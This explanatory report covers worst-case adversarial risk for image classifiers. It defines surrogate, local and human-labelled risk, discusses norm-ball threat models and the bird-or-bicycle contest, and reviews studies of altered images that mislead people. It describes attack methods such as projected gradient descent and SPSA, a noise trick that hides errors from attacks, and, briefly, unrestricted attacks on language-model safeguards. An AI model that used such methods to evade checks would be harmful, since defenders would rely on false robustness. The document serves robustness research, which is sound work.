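# Worst-case adversarial risk: what it means and how to estimate it when the attacker may choose any input

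## Average error, worst-case error and threat models

Worst-case adversarial risk is the loss that a machine learning model incurs on the most damaging input an attacker could give it. Researchers ordinarily measure a model's average error instead, by running it on inputs that were not in its training data and dividing the number of errors by the number of inputs. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a classifier, a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, errs on one ordinary input in a billion. Its average error is almost zero, but an attacker who may choose any input can choose one that it gets wrong.

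Ordinary testing would give little warning of such a failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) puts the chance that a million random trials expose it at just under 0.1%. People who search for failures on purpose do much better. They find adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the current interest in these to work by Szegedy and colleagues, who took images that a strong classifier labelled correctly and changed the label by altering the pixels so slightly that people typically saw no difference.

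### From expected risk to obscurity

The standard vocabulary for the gap between average and worst case comes from Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They start from the expected risk, the quantity that ordinary training tries to make small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the distribution of ordinary input-label pairs. The model $m$ has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and $m_\theta(x)$ is its output on $x$. The loss $\ell$ measures how bad that output is, given the correct label; in the simplest version, it is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs drawn from $D$. The average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of this expected loss.

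The worst-case risk replaces the average by a supremum, which is the largest value or, where no largest value exists, the lowest ceiling above all of them:

$$\sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(m_\theta(x),\,y)$$

The support, $\mathrm{supp}(D)$, is roughly the set of pairs that $D$ can produce, however rarely. Nobody can compute this directly. A naive search would have to cover the whole input space, which grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. The search would also require knowing in advance which pairs of input and label belong to the support, but the relation between inputs and labels is what the model is meant to learn.

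Uesato and colleagues therefore fall back on a proxy, the local adversarial risk:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

The neighbourhood $N_\epsilon(x)$ contains the points of the support that lie within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, under some chosen measure of distance. One draws an ordinary input, looks for the worst point near it, and averages the result over many ordinary inputs. The inner supremum is still too hard to compute exactly, so in practice an attack stands in for it. An attack $f$ is an algorithm that takes the parameters, the input and the label and returns one altered input from the neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent, a common choice, repeatedly nudges the pixels in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it has strayed too far. The loss that one particular attack achieves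 is the surrogate risk,

$$\hat L(\theta,f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \ell\big(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big),$$

and what the attack misses is the model's obscurity to that attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f)$$

Suppose a model mislabels 10 of 1,000 test images, so its expected risk is about 1%. For 300 of the images, including those 10, some picture within distance $\epsilon$ fools the model, so the local adversarial risk is about 30%. An attack finds such a picture for only 180 of them, which makes the surrogate risk 18% and the model's obscurity to that attack the remaining 12 percentage points. The worst-case risk is 1, since a single mislabelled image is enough to establish it. A researcher sees the 1% and the 18% but not the 30%, so a reported "82% robust accuracy" reflects the attack's limits as well as the model's. Uesato and colleagues tested five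 published defences and found that for two of them, obscurity made up most of the adversarial risk.

Local adversarial risk is a lower bound on worst-case risk, and the argument is short. Fix an ordinary pair $(x,y)$. Every $x'$ in the neighbourhood lies in the support by definition, and if $y$ is still the correct label at $x'$, then $(x',y)$ is among the pairs over which the worst-case supremum runs. The largest loss in the neighbourhood is therefore at most the largest loss anywhere. An average of numbers that all stay under a ceiling stays under it too. The surrogate risk is lower again (or equal), because the attack returns a single point of the neighbourhood and the supremum is at least as large as the loss at any single point. Hence

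$$\hat L(\theta,f)\ \le\ L(\theta)\ \le\ \sup_{(x,y)\in \mathrm{supp}(D)} \ell(m_\theta(x),\,y).$$

The proof depends on the condition that $y$ is still the correct label at $x'$. Uesato and colleagues meet it by assuming an $\epsilon$ small enough that the true label never changes inside the neighbourhood. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) examine what happens without that assumption. They found that earlier papers variously compared the model's prediction on the altered input with its prediction on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered input. Only a mismatch with the last of these guarantees that the model has made a mistake. The three comparisons agree when the model classifies the originals correctly and small changes never change the true label, but these conditions can fail, and for some simple learning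 problems the resulting bounds differ considerably. Suppose a small change turns a handwritten 3 into a plain 5 and the classifier correctly labels it a 5. Local adversarial risk is computed with the original's label, so this counts as an error. A flawless classifier would then have a positive local risk and a worst-case risk of zero, and the inequality would be false.

### Human labels in place of dataset labels

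An attacker has no reason to stay inside the support of anyone's dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that people agree on the labels of many inputs that would never turn up in the data, partly because researchers clean and standardise what goes into a dataset. To cover these, the definition has to get its correct answers from people. Let $U$ be the set of unambiguous inputs, those to which all human judges confidently give the same label, and let $H(x)$ be that label. The worst-case risk over unambiguous inputs is then

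$$W_U(\theta)=\sup_{x\in U}\ \ell(m_\theta(x),\,H(x)).$$

The notation is this report's own, but similar definitions have been published. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) use an "oracle" to represent human judgement and define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image in the oracle's domain on which the classifier and the oracle disagree. Their domain consists of images that look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) widens it to any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not. $U$ uses this wider domain, so it includes a crude cartoon of a bicycle if everybody sees a bicycle. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle a "garbage class" for inputs that nobody could label. $U$ excludes these inputs and also those over which people hesitate.

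Usage still varies. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, describes existing usage as imprecise and proposes a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from a reference image and people must not notice the change. This definition excludes images made from scratch, which count in full toward $W_U$.

When the loss is always 0 or 1, $W_U$ is also either 0 or 1, because it is a supremum of zeros and ones. It equals 1 if the model fails on at least one allowed input, and 0 otherwise. A model that fails on a single picture out of everything people can recognise therefore scores 1, and so does a model that gets every second photograph wrong. Repairing 99 of 100 known failures leaves $W_U$ at 1.

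With a two-valued loss, worst-case risk shows only whether a failing input exists, so attacker effort, probability of failure and severity need separate definitions. Attacker effort is the work needed to find a failing input. The probability of failure is an expected risk under an input distribution that somebody has to choose and defend. Measuring severity requires a loss with more than two values, so that the supremum gives the worst harm. Two models that both have a worst-case risk of 1 can differ on each of these measures, and the one that is harder to attack does not necessarily fail less often.

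Local adversarial risk is also a graded measure, but only because it averages over inputs. With a loss of 0 or 1, it is the share of ordinary inputs that have an error nearby. Gilmer and colleagues note that this is an expectation over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. Carlini and colleagues describe another graded measure, the average distance from an ordinary input to the nearest error. For attacks that can change an input by any amount, they recommend reporting this distance instead of the success rate, which should reach 100% with enough distortion.

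### What a norm ball does for the researcher

Most research on adversarial examples has nevertheless measured the local quantity, usually with a norm ball as the neighbourhood. A norm measures the size of a change. For images, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of pixels altered. A norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image contains every image that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in that norm.

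Researchers who use the ball don't have to ask anyone what an altered picture shows. The image at the centre comes from a dataset and already has a label, and if small changes never alter what a picture shows, that label holds throughout the ball. A program can then try any number of altered images and immediately check which of the model's answers are wrong. Song and colleagues make the same point about earlier work, in which researchers knew the right answer only because each test image was close to a labelled one.

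Outside the ball, a person has to judge what each image shows. Song and colleagues trained a generative model to draw handwritten digits from scratch, kept the ones that a target classifier misread, and paid five crowd workers per image to identify the digit. One target had a certificate, a proof that for 94.2% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, no change of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could make it err. An attack inside the balls could therefore succeed on at most 5.8% of the images. The classifier got all of the images drawn from scratch wrong, and the workers confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The 5.8% is a share of the dataset and the 88.8% is a share of the attacker's own images, so the two are not directly comparable. Song and colleagues also concede that they did not break the defence, since its certificate did not cover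 images outside the balls. Their result does show that a classifier with a strong certificate inside the balls can still make many errors outside them.

The assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball can also fail. Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to MNIST digits that would make people read a different digit. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, human readers switched their label for 21% of the images altered by an algorithm and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The team then tried these images on a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4. The classifier kept its original answer, as certified, when the correct answer had changed, so it agreed with the human readers on 60% of the algorithm's images and 12% of the handmade ones.

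A radius of 0.4 is arguably too large to expect labels to survive it, but the same problem has since appeared on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It took longer to appear with these richer images because models were not robust enough to expose it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a then-record accuracy of 73.71% under a standard suite of attacks. It also found that people failed to classify much of what the model still got wrong, so part of the remaining "error" consists of pictures with no clear right answer.

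A better measure of distance would help, but building a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if any two inputs with the same label are closer to each other than either is to any input with another label. With such a distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new input correctly, by giving it the label of its nearest example. With a misaligned distance, every radius causes errors, because a small ball leaves out altered pictures that still show the same thing and a large one includes pictures that show something else.

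Carlini and colleagues know these limits but still defend the ball as a research tool. They argue that it gives a precise definition that one can compute in principle, and that a model that fails inside small balls will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. They add that success inside the balls does not carry over to such attackers.

How little the balls cover is the subject of a calculation by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They consider images of 229 by 229 pixels, each pixel with 256 possible values, which makes $256^{229^2}$ images in all. Around each of 40,152 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they place an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 16 and allow 32 values per pixel within it. The share of all images that lie in at least one ball is then at most

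$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} = 40{,}152\times\left(\tfrac18\right)^{52{,}441}\approx 10^{-47{,}354}.$$

The appendix gives $10^{-4{,}494}$, which does not follow from its own formula and is presumably a mistake. It also makes two smaller mistakes. It counts 32 possible values for a change of up to 16 in either direction, but there are 33, which moves the exponent to about −46,654. It also ignores colour; with three colour channels per pixel and the original 32 values, the exponent would be about −142,072. Correcting these mistakes does not change the conclusion that the share is vanishingly small.

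However, the calculation gives the share of all $256^{229^2}$ pixel arrays that the balls cover, and nearly all of those arrays are noise that nobody could label, so they lie outside $U$. The share of *recognisable* pictures that the balls cover matters more, but there is no comparable count for it. The calculation also doesn't show that models fail outside the balls. Evidence for that has to come from actual failures, such as the digits of Song and colleagues or the ordinary image rotations and shifts that Brown and colleagues cite.

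### What attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues asked which restrictions bind real attackers, and sorted the possibilities by what the attacker may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no person could tell | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirates crop or re-film a pay-per-view boxing match so that copyright software does not recognise the stream |
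| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would strike a person as a real input | People on a blacklist disguise their faces to get past a recognition camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain content or payload | Spammers compose image adverts from scratch to slip through a mail filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

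Gilmer and colleagues offer these cases as sketches. Spam and evasive streaming happen every day, and others had already demonstrated attacks on a phone's face recognition, but the blacklist case is hypothetical. The first row matches the norm-ball research most closely, but Gilmer and colleagues question its usual motivating example, in which someone imperceptibly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. They argue that the same person could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which would require no knowledge of machine learning and be more likely to work. In the streaming case, viewers want the pirate to evade detection, so they tolerate visible changes. An attacker may well prefer a change that nobody notices, but will use a cruder one if the subtle one fails.

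$W_U$ belongs in the fourth row, with the class as the content. The picture must plainly show a bird, but it can be any bird. The literature often calls such attackers unconstrained, which is loose because a truly unconstrained attacker may also submit static. Static that opens a phone lock is a clear failure. But static has no correct label for a program that sorts birds from bicycles, so it cannot count as a mistake under $W_U$.

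The taxonomy also covers what the attacker knows and who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. The worst-case formulas use the reverse order, with the parameters $\theta$ fixed before the supremum is taken over the inputs. They leave out the attacker's knowledge because whether a failing image exists does not depend on whether the attacker has seen the model's code. Secrecy can only make such an image harder to find.

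### Whether a robustness claim must name a threat model

Security researchers usually hold that a claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues write that without one, proposed defences are "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". A defence is not falsifiable if its designer can answer each successful attack by saying that it was not the sort they had in mind. It is trivially falsifiable if every attack is allowed, because an attacker could then flip bits in the model's stored weights or paint over a picture until it shows something else. An attack outside the stated limits may be informative, but it does not break the defence. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*, a post on his website, Carlini blames reviewers for rejecting papers that do not claim to work under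 every threat model, and says that papers claiming strong results under all of them are simply wrong.

Brown and colleagues nevertheless set a goal that doesn't depend on a starting image or a distance from one. They proposed that a model should never make a confident mistake on an unambiguous input, where a confident mistake is a wrong label given without abstaining. A single image can refute the claim that a model meets this goal, provided the judges agree on what the image shows. An attacker can't refute it trivially by painting over a bird until it becomes a bicycle, because the correct label changes along with the picture. The human judges meet the standard, since they make no mistakes on $U$ by construction. Brown and colleagues said in 2018 that all known machine learning systems made blatant, confident errors when facing an adversary, so the claim was false for those systems, though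 still meaningful.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) objects that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence, and so are more useful as a sanity check than as a realistic threat. This objection can be answered with the same reasoning. For image classifiers, the check works by replacing one picture with another and keeping the old label. If $\epsilon$ in the formula for local adversarial risk grows until the neighbourhood includes every picture, any classifier that gives more than one answer has a risk of 1. This is true even of a perfect classifier, because there is always another picture to which it correctly gives a different label. With human labels, the perfect classifier keeps its risk of 0, so the objection holds for dataset labels but not for $W_U$.

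Brown and colleagues do have a threat model. The attacker wants the model to make a confident mistake, knows everything about it, including its weights, and may submit any unambiguous image. Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 guide, so the two hardly represent opposing camps. It is still disputed whether the set of permitted inputs must be narrow enough for somebody to search it or prove something about it.

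The security view is stronger on that point. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because one has to show that *no* attack works. Schwinn and colleagues describe how researchers bound worst-case error from below with attacks and from above with certificates. For a norm ball, both bounds are available at least in principle. For $U$, no certificate is available, because a proof needs a formal description of all the pictures that people find unambiguous, and nobody has one. The lower bound is also weak. With a loss of 0 or 1, a failed attack gives only the trivial bound $W_U\ge 0$, while a successful one shows that $W_U=1$, so testing can quickly refute "no confident mistakes" but can never confirm it.

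Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the broad attack space has become the default for large language models. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so researchers confined the attacker to a ball around each input, within which the correct answer should stay the same. A rule that a model should never give harmful instructions applies to every prompt, so there is no label to preserve, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Rando and colleagues do not count this as progress, because they think the problem has become harder to define and measure. They warn that another decade of work may yield little. Schwinn and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and ask for narrower problems with measurable objectives.

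Their worry also shows that the reply by Brown and colleagues depends on people agreeing about what counts as a failure. One picture can refute a classifier because people agree about birds and bicycles. They agree much less about harm. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work, and that a prompt that merely asks a model to repeat a harmful text reveals nothing new. When judges cannot agree that an output is a failure, a single example does not refute a model, so the case for spelling out the threat model in detail is stronger.

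## Which inputs count: human judges and the bird-or-bicycle contest

The definition of $W_U$ doesn't specify who decides which pictures are unambiguous and what they show. In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which panels of human judges would do this. The contest seems never to have got past its warm-up, but its published rules explain how people could check whether a model makes confident mistakes, and they show where such a check can go wrong.

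### The rules

A model in the contest receives an image and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can reliably tell birds from bicycles in almost any picture, and because standard classifiers already get every answer right on ordinary test photographs. They also wanted a task too hard for a hand-written program, so that they wouldn't have to require entrants to use machine learning. They expected that, under such a rule, the best entries would cluster at the edge of whatever definition of machine learning they adopted.

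Defenders submit models and publish everything about them, including the training code and trained weights. A model is disqualified if its code is unreadable. It must first pass a test on a private set of clean images, which stops it from abstaining on everything. The proposal's main text requires 80% accuracy on this set. Under the stricter rule in the appendix, the model may abstain on at most a fifth of the images and must make no errors on the rest. The model must also withstand every attack image submitted so far and process at least one image a minute on a single graphics processor.

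Attackers look for one image that the model gets wrong. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) allows them to use any technique, including photography, 3D rendering, compositing in an image editor and generative models. Each team may submit up to ten images a day. At the end of every week, the organisers publish the new images and send them to the judges. The defence is broken if the judges accept an image and the model has given it the wrong label instead of abstaining.

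Prizes depend on "staking" a defence, which means putting up a small sum for whoever breaks it. Every few weeks, a review board stakes the entries it thinks have some chance of surviving. A team can also stake its own entry and gets the money back if nobody breaks it. The first staked defence to last 90 days wins half of the prize pool. If several defences staked in the same batch survive, they share that award. The other half funds the attackers' prizes. Brown and colleagues left the size of the pool to be decided later.

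Defenders may appeal to the board if they find an accepted image ambiguous, and the board calls in more judges or decides itself. Attackers may appeal a rejection only in exceptional cases, since they can usually upload a similar image instead. The board may overrule the judges, but it must explain why publicly. Board members can't win prizes.

### What the judges answer

At least three judges look at each image. They say whether it contains a bird, or a depiction of a bird, anywhere in the picture, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. Each question has four possible answers:

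- definitely yes
- not sure, but the best guess is yes
- not sure, but the best guess is no
- definitely no

To give either of the two definite answers, a judge must also be confident that no other judge will guess the opposite. A judge therefore has to predict what other people will see as well as report what is in the picture. This suits a definition of "unambiguous" based on agreement.

If an image seems to contain a bird or a bicycle but not both, the judge marks the pixels of the largest one and answers three more questions about it: whether it is complete, with no part outside the frame; whether it is unobstructed; and whether it is a real bird or bicycle rather than a painting, toy or sculpture. A photorealistic rendering is allowed. The image counts only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, the object takes up at least half of the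 image, and it meets those three conditions.

These conditions make the contest's set of valid images much smaller than $U$. The judges would have to reject a crude cartoon of a bicycle because it is a depiction, and a sharp photograph of a sparrow because the bird fills only a tenth of the frame, although anyone could tell what either image shows. Brown and Olsson say they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders. An image that breaks a defence under the contest's rules also shows that $W_U=1$ with a two-valued loss, provided that the judges were right about the image. But a defence that nobody can break under those rules may still fail on images the rules exclude, such as cartoons and distant sparrows.

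### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks to make sure somebody could solve the task under easier conditions. They used 1,000 images altered by SPSA, which needs only the model's output scores; 1,000 images rotated and shifted by trying out a grid of positions; and 100 images from the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answers. They also measured accuracy on clean images and on images with common corruptions such as noise.

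The scoreboard gives accuracy at 80% coverage, which lets a model leave a fifth of the images unanswered. The ResNets in the table are standard image classifiers without any defence.

| Entry | Clean | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on extra bird and bicycle images | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
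| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The undefended classifiers were almost perfect on clean images but misclassified nearly every image altered by SPSA. Fifteen months after the announcement, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato reported a perfect score on every attack. The organisers had taken the SPSA attack from the 2018 paper on adversarial risk, whose lead author was Uesato.

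Brown and colleagues had warned that some high scores in the warm-up would mean little. They demonstrated this with a "defence" of their own that leaves the model's mistakes in place but prevents two attacks, the boundary attack and SPSA, from finding them. It adds a little random noise to each image before classifying it, then reports 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other instead of the model's actual scores. The boundary attack follows the border between the images that the model calls birds and those that it calls bicycles, and it fails because the noise moves that border slightly at every query. SPSA estimates which changes to the image would raise the probability of the wrong class, but an output that is always exactly 0 or 1 rarely changes when the image changes slightly.

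The trick doesn't work against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries every position on its grid without guidance from the model. The 100% that Qin and Uesato reported on rotations and shifts is therefore harder to dismiss than the same score on the other two attacks would be. But all the attacks were public and fixed in advance, so a model can do well on them and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

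The organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest, but the launch seems not to have happened. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, dates the last change to the contest's code to 17 September 2020. So it remains unknown how the entry by Qin and Uesato would have fared against people free to submit any picture.

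### How judging errors add up

A single accepted image breaks a defence, so even rare errors by the judges matter. Suppose that a team submits ten images a day for 90 days, or 900 in all, and that none of them is valid because a careful person would hesitate over each one. Since the attackers have the model, they can make sure that it gives every image the label they need. Suppose also that each judge is wrongly certain about 5% of these images, in the way that suits the attacker. If three judges err independently, the expected number of invalid images that pass is

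$$900\times 0.05^3\approx 0.11,$$

which gives the team a chance of about 11% of breaking a sound defence. With 50 such teams the expected number rises to about 5.6, and the defence would almost certainly fall.

Assuming that the judges err independently is optimistic, because they all look at the same picture, and whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If they always make the same errors, three judges are no better than one, and $900\times0.05=45$ invalid images from a single team pass. The true figure presumably lies between 0.11 and 45, and attackers have an incentive to push it upward by choosing pictures that mislead all the judges in the same way.

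Attackers can also resubmit. If half of all people would be certain about an image and the other half would hesitate, the image has a one in eight chance of passing a panel of three. If an attacker uploads ten slight variants of it, each to a fresh panel, the chance that at least one is accepted is $1-(7/8)^{10}$, or about 74%.

More judges would help if their errors were independent. With five judges instead of three, the expected number of invalid images from 50 teams falls from 5.6 to 0.014. But a larger panel also rejects more valid images. If each judge hesitates over 5% of valid images, three judges reject 14% of them, five reject 23% and ten reject 40%. The extra rejections may be acceptable, because an attacker whose valid image is rejected can send another, while a defender who loses to an invalid image is eliminated unless an appeal succeeds.

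The proposal guards against both kinds of error. Defenders can appeal when they think the judges should not have accepted an image. Before anyone wins the defence prize, the review board also checks that every image the judges rejected was invalid, so that a weak defence is less likely to win just because the judges were too strict.

### Whether an attacker can mislead the judges

The judges' mistakes discussed so far were accidental. An attacker might also try to alter a picture to change what people see, and several research groups have tested whether this is possible.

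Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and gave them a little over two seconds to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. They had altered some photographs to fool ten classifiers with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. No pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale of 255. For comparison, they also added the same alteration upside down, which disturbs the photograph by the same amount but changed the answers of their two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright alteration.

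This could still mean that the upright alteration happens to cover more of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither label was right. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to a classifier, and could answer only "cat" or "dog". People chose the targeted label more than half of the time, so the alteration must have influenced what they saw as well as making the picture harder to read.

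Contest judges are under no such time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that, with brief viewing, errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control, apparently in the same 38 people. When they repeated the cat-and-dog test with other participants and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the control. They concede that the alteration may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture.

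Their main experiments used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In each experiment, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a certain class. For example, they might choose which of two versions of an omelette photograph looked more like a cat. In one experiment with changes of only 2 levels, people picked the version that the alteration favoured on 52% of trials, a statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by chance. A neural network not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. However, when participants labelled single images, they made few errors even at 16 levels. Changes of this size seem to influence comparisons without changing the label that a contest judge would give.

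Larger changes can affect people's answers much more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. Each image had 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the alteration could measure up to 30 in the $\ell_2$ norm, or about 0.08 per value if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the alteration was designed to make the image look like a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with an ordinary classifier had very little effect.

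Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave largely the same results. This suggests haste alone doesn't explain the effect, but 800 milliseconds is still far from unlimited inspection. Gaziv and colleagues also required answers from only two people per image, which is too few to tell whether a whole panel would be certain of the new animal.

### Fooled people or changed pictures

These people may not have made a mistake, a possibility that Elsayed and colleagues raise themselves. They argue that the brief viewers of their own images were fooled, because people who can look for longer generally still see the original animal. They write that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will first need a better source of correct answers than human labels.

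Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label of the starting photograph. But an $\ell_2$ change of 30 can be enough to replace the object in the photograph. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, and one of a hermit crab in which a change of 22 replaces the crab with a strawberry. A person who then answers "pineapple" for the first image is correct. Some of the altered photographs in Gaziv and colleagues' study may likewise be good pictures of the new animal, in which case the original label is no longer correct.

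With $W_U$ the question can't arise, because the correct label is whatever the judges confidently see. Elsayed and colleagues reject definitions of this kind because they make it impossible for people to be wrong. They see an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a *mistake*, and they give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on what anybody thinks. The human standard does little harm for birds and bicycles, since what a picture shows is largely a matter of what people see in it. It would work badly for a program that looks for cancer in photographs of moles, because a biopsy could prove a whole panel of confident judges wrong.

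How researchers ask the question also affects how misled people appear to be. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate how machines would label many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It fell to nearly chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They suspect that participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

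This dispute matters for how to run a panel. When people must pick one of two labels, even a faint resemblance can decide their answer. The contest's judges can say that they are unsure, and one unsure judge is enough to reject an image. Most of the images that influenced people in these experiments would therefore be rejected and would not count against the defence. The images altered by Gaziv and colleagues are the most likely exception, but nobody has tested them with a panel under the contest's rules.

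### When the right answer changes and the model's does not

An attacker can also change what a picture shows to people while the model keeps its old answer. Tramèr and colleagues call such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, and they made theirs from handwritten digits. Their algorithm takes a digit and searches the training images for a different digit that small rotations and shifts can bring close to it. In one version, it then copies over only some of the pixels in which the two differ. It never uses a model. In a set of 100 images with a median of 25 altered pixels, at least 70% of the human evaluators agreed on a new digit for 55 images.

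On the successful images, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time, while five classifiers built to resist attacks did so only 27% to 58% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that models trained to ignore meaningless changes also learn to ignore some meaningful ones. This problem is hard to see when models are scored against the dataset's labels. On the algorithm's images, the certified classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time.

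These failures count toward $W_U$ just as ordinary adversarial examples do, because the model mislabels a picture that people can read. How the attacker made the picture doesn't matter. However, Tramèr and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 70% of evaluators agreed on its new label, which is a looser rule than the contest's. An image that only just meets the 70% threshold would get that label from all three randomly chosen judges about a third of the time ($0.7^3\approx0.34$). By contrast, all evaluators agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

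In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from people's answers that around 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on this test. If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 points that their best model lost are not clear mistakes. The estimate is rough because the human study was small, but a separate extrapolation from models of different sizes gave a similar figure, with accuracy expected to level off near 90% however large the models become.

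Recent work has moved from altering existing images to generating new ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared, in pairs, four ImageNet classifiers that are among the most resistant to small changes. They used a search algorithm to steer an image generator until the two classifiers labeled an image differently, for example as a lion and a race car, both with high confidence if possible. Sixty people then judged the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people per image. They chose between the two labels and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

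The four classifiers agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted the same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' low figures are less damaging than they seem, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers. Exactly one of them agrees with whatever a participant chooses, so their average has to be 50%. One of the four could still have matched people's answers closely, which would have meant that the disagreements came from errors by the others, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

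If people can label a picture in this set without doubt, at least one of the two classifiers behind it has failed on that picture. Reznik and colleagues found these failures without limiting their search to images close to a photograph. But not all of the pictures would pass a contest panel. When three people choose between two labels and are not unanimous, exactly one pair agrees. If pairs agree 81.3% of the time, groups of three are unanimous about 72% of the time, since $(3\times0.813-1)/2\approx0.72$. Requiring all three to be certain would lower that share further.

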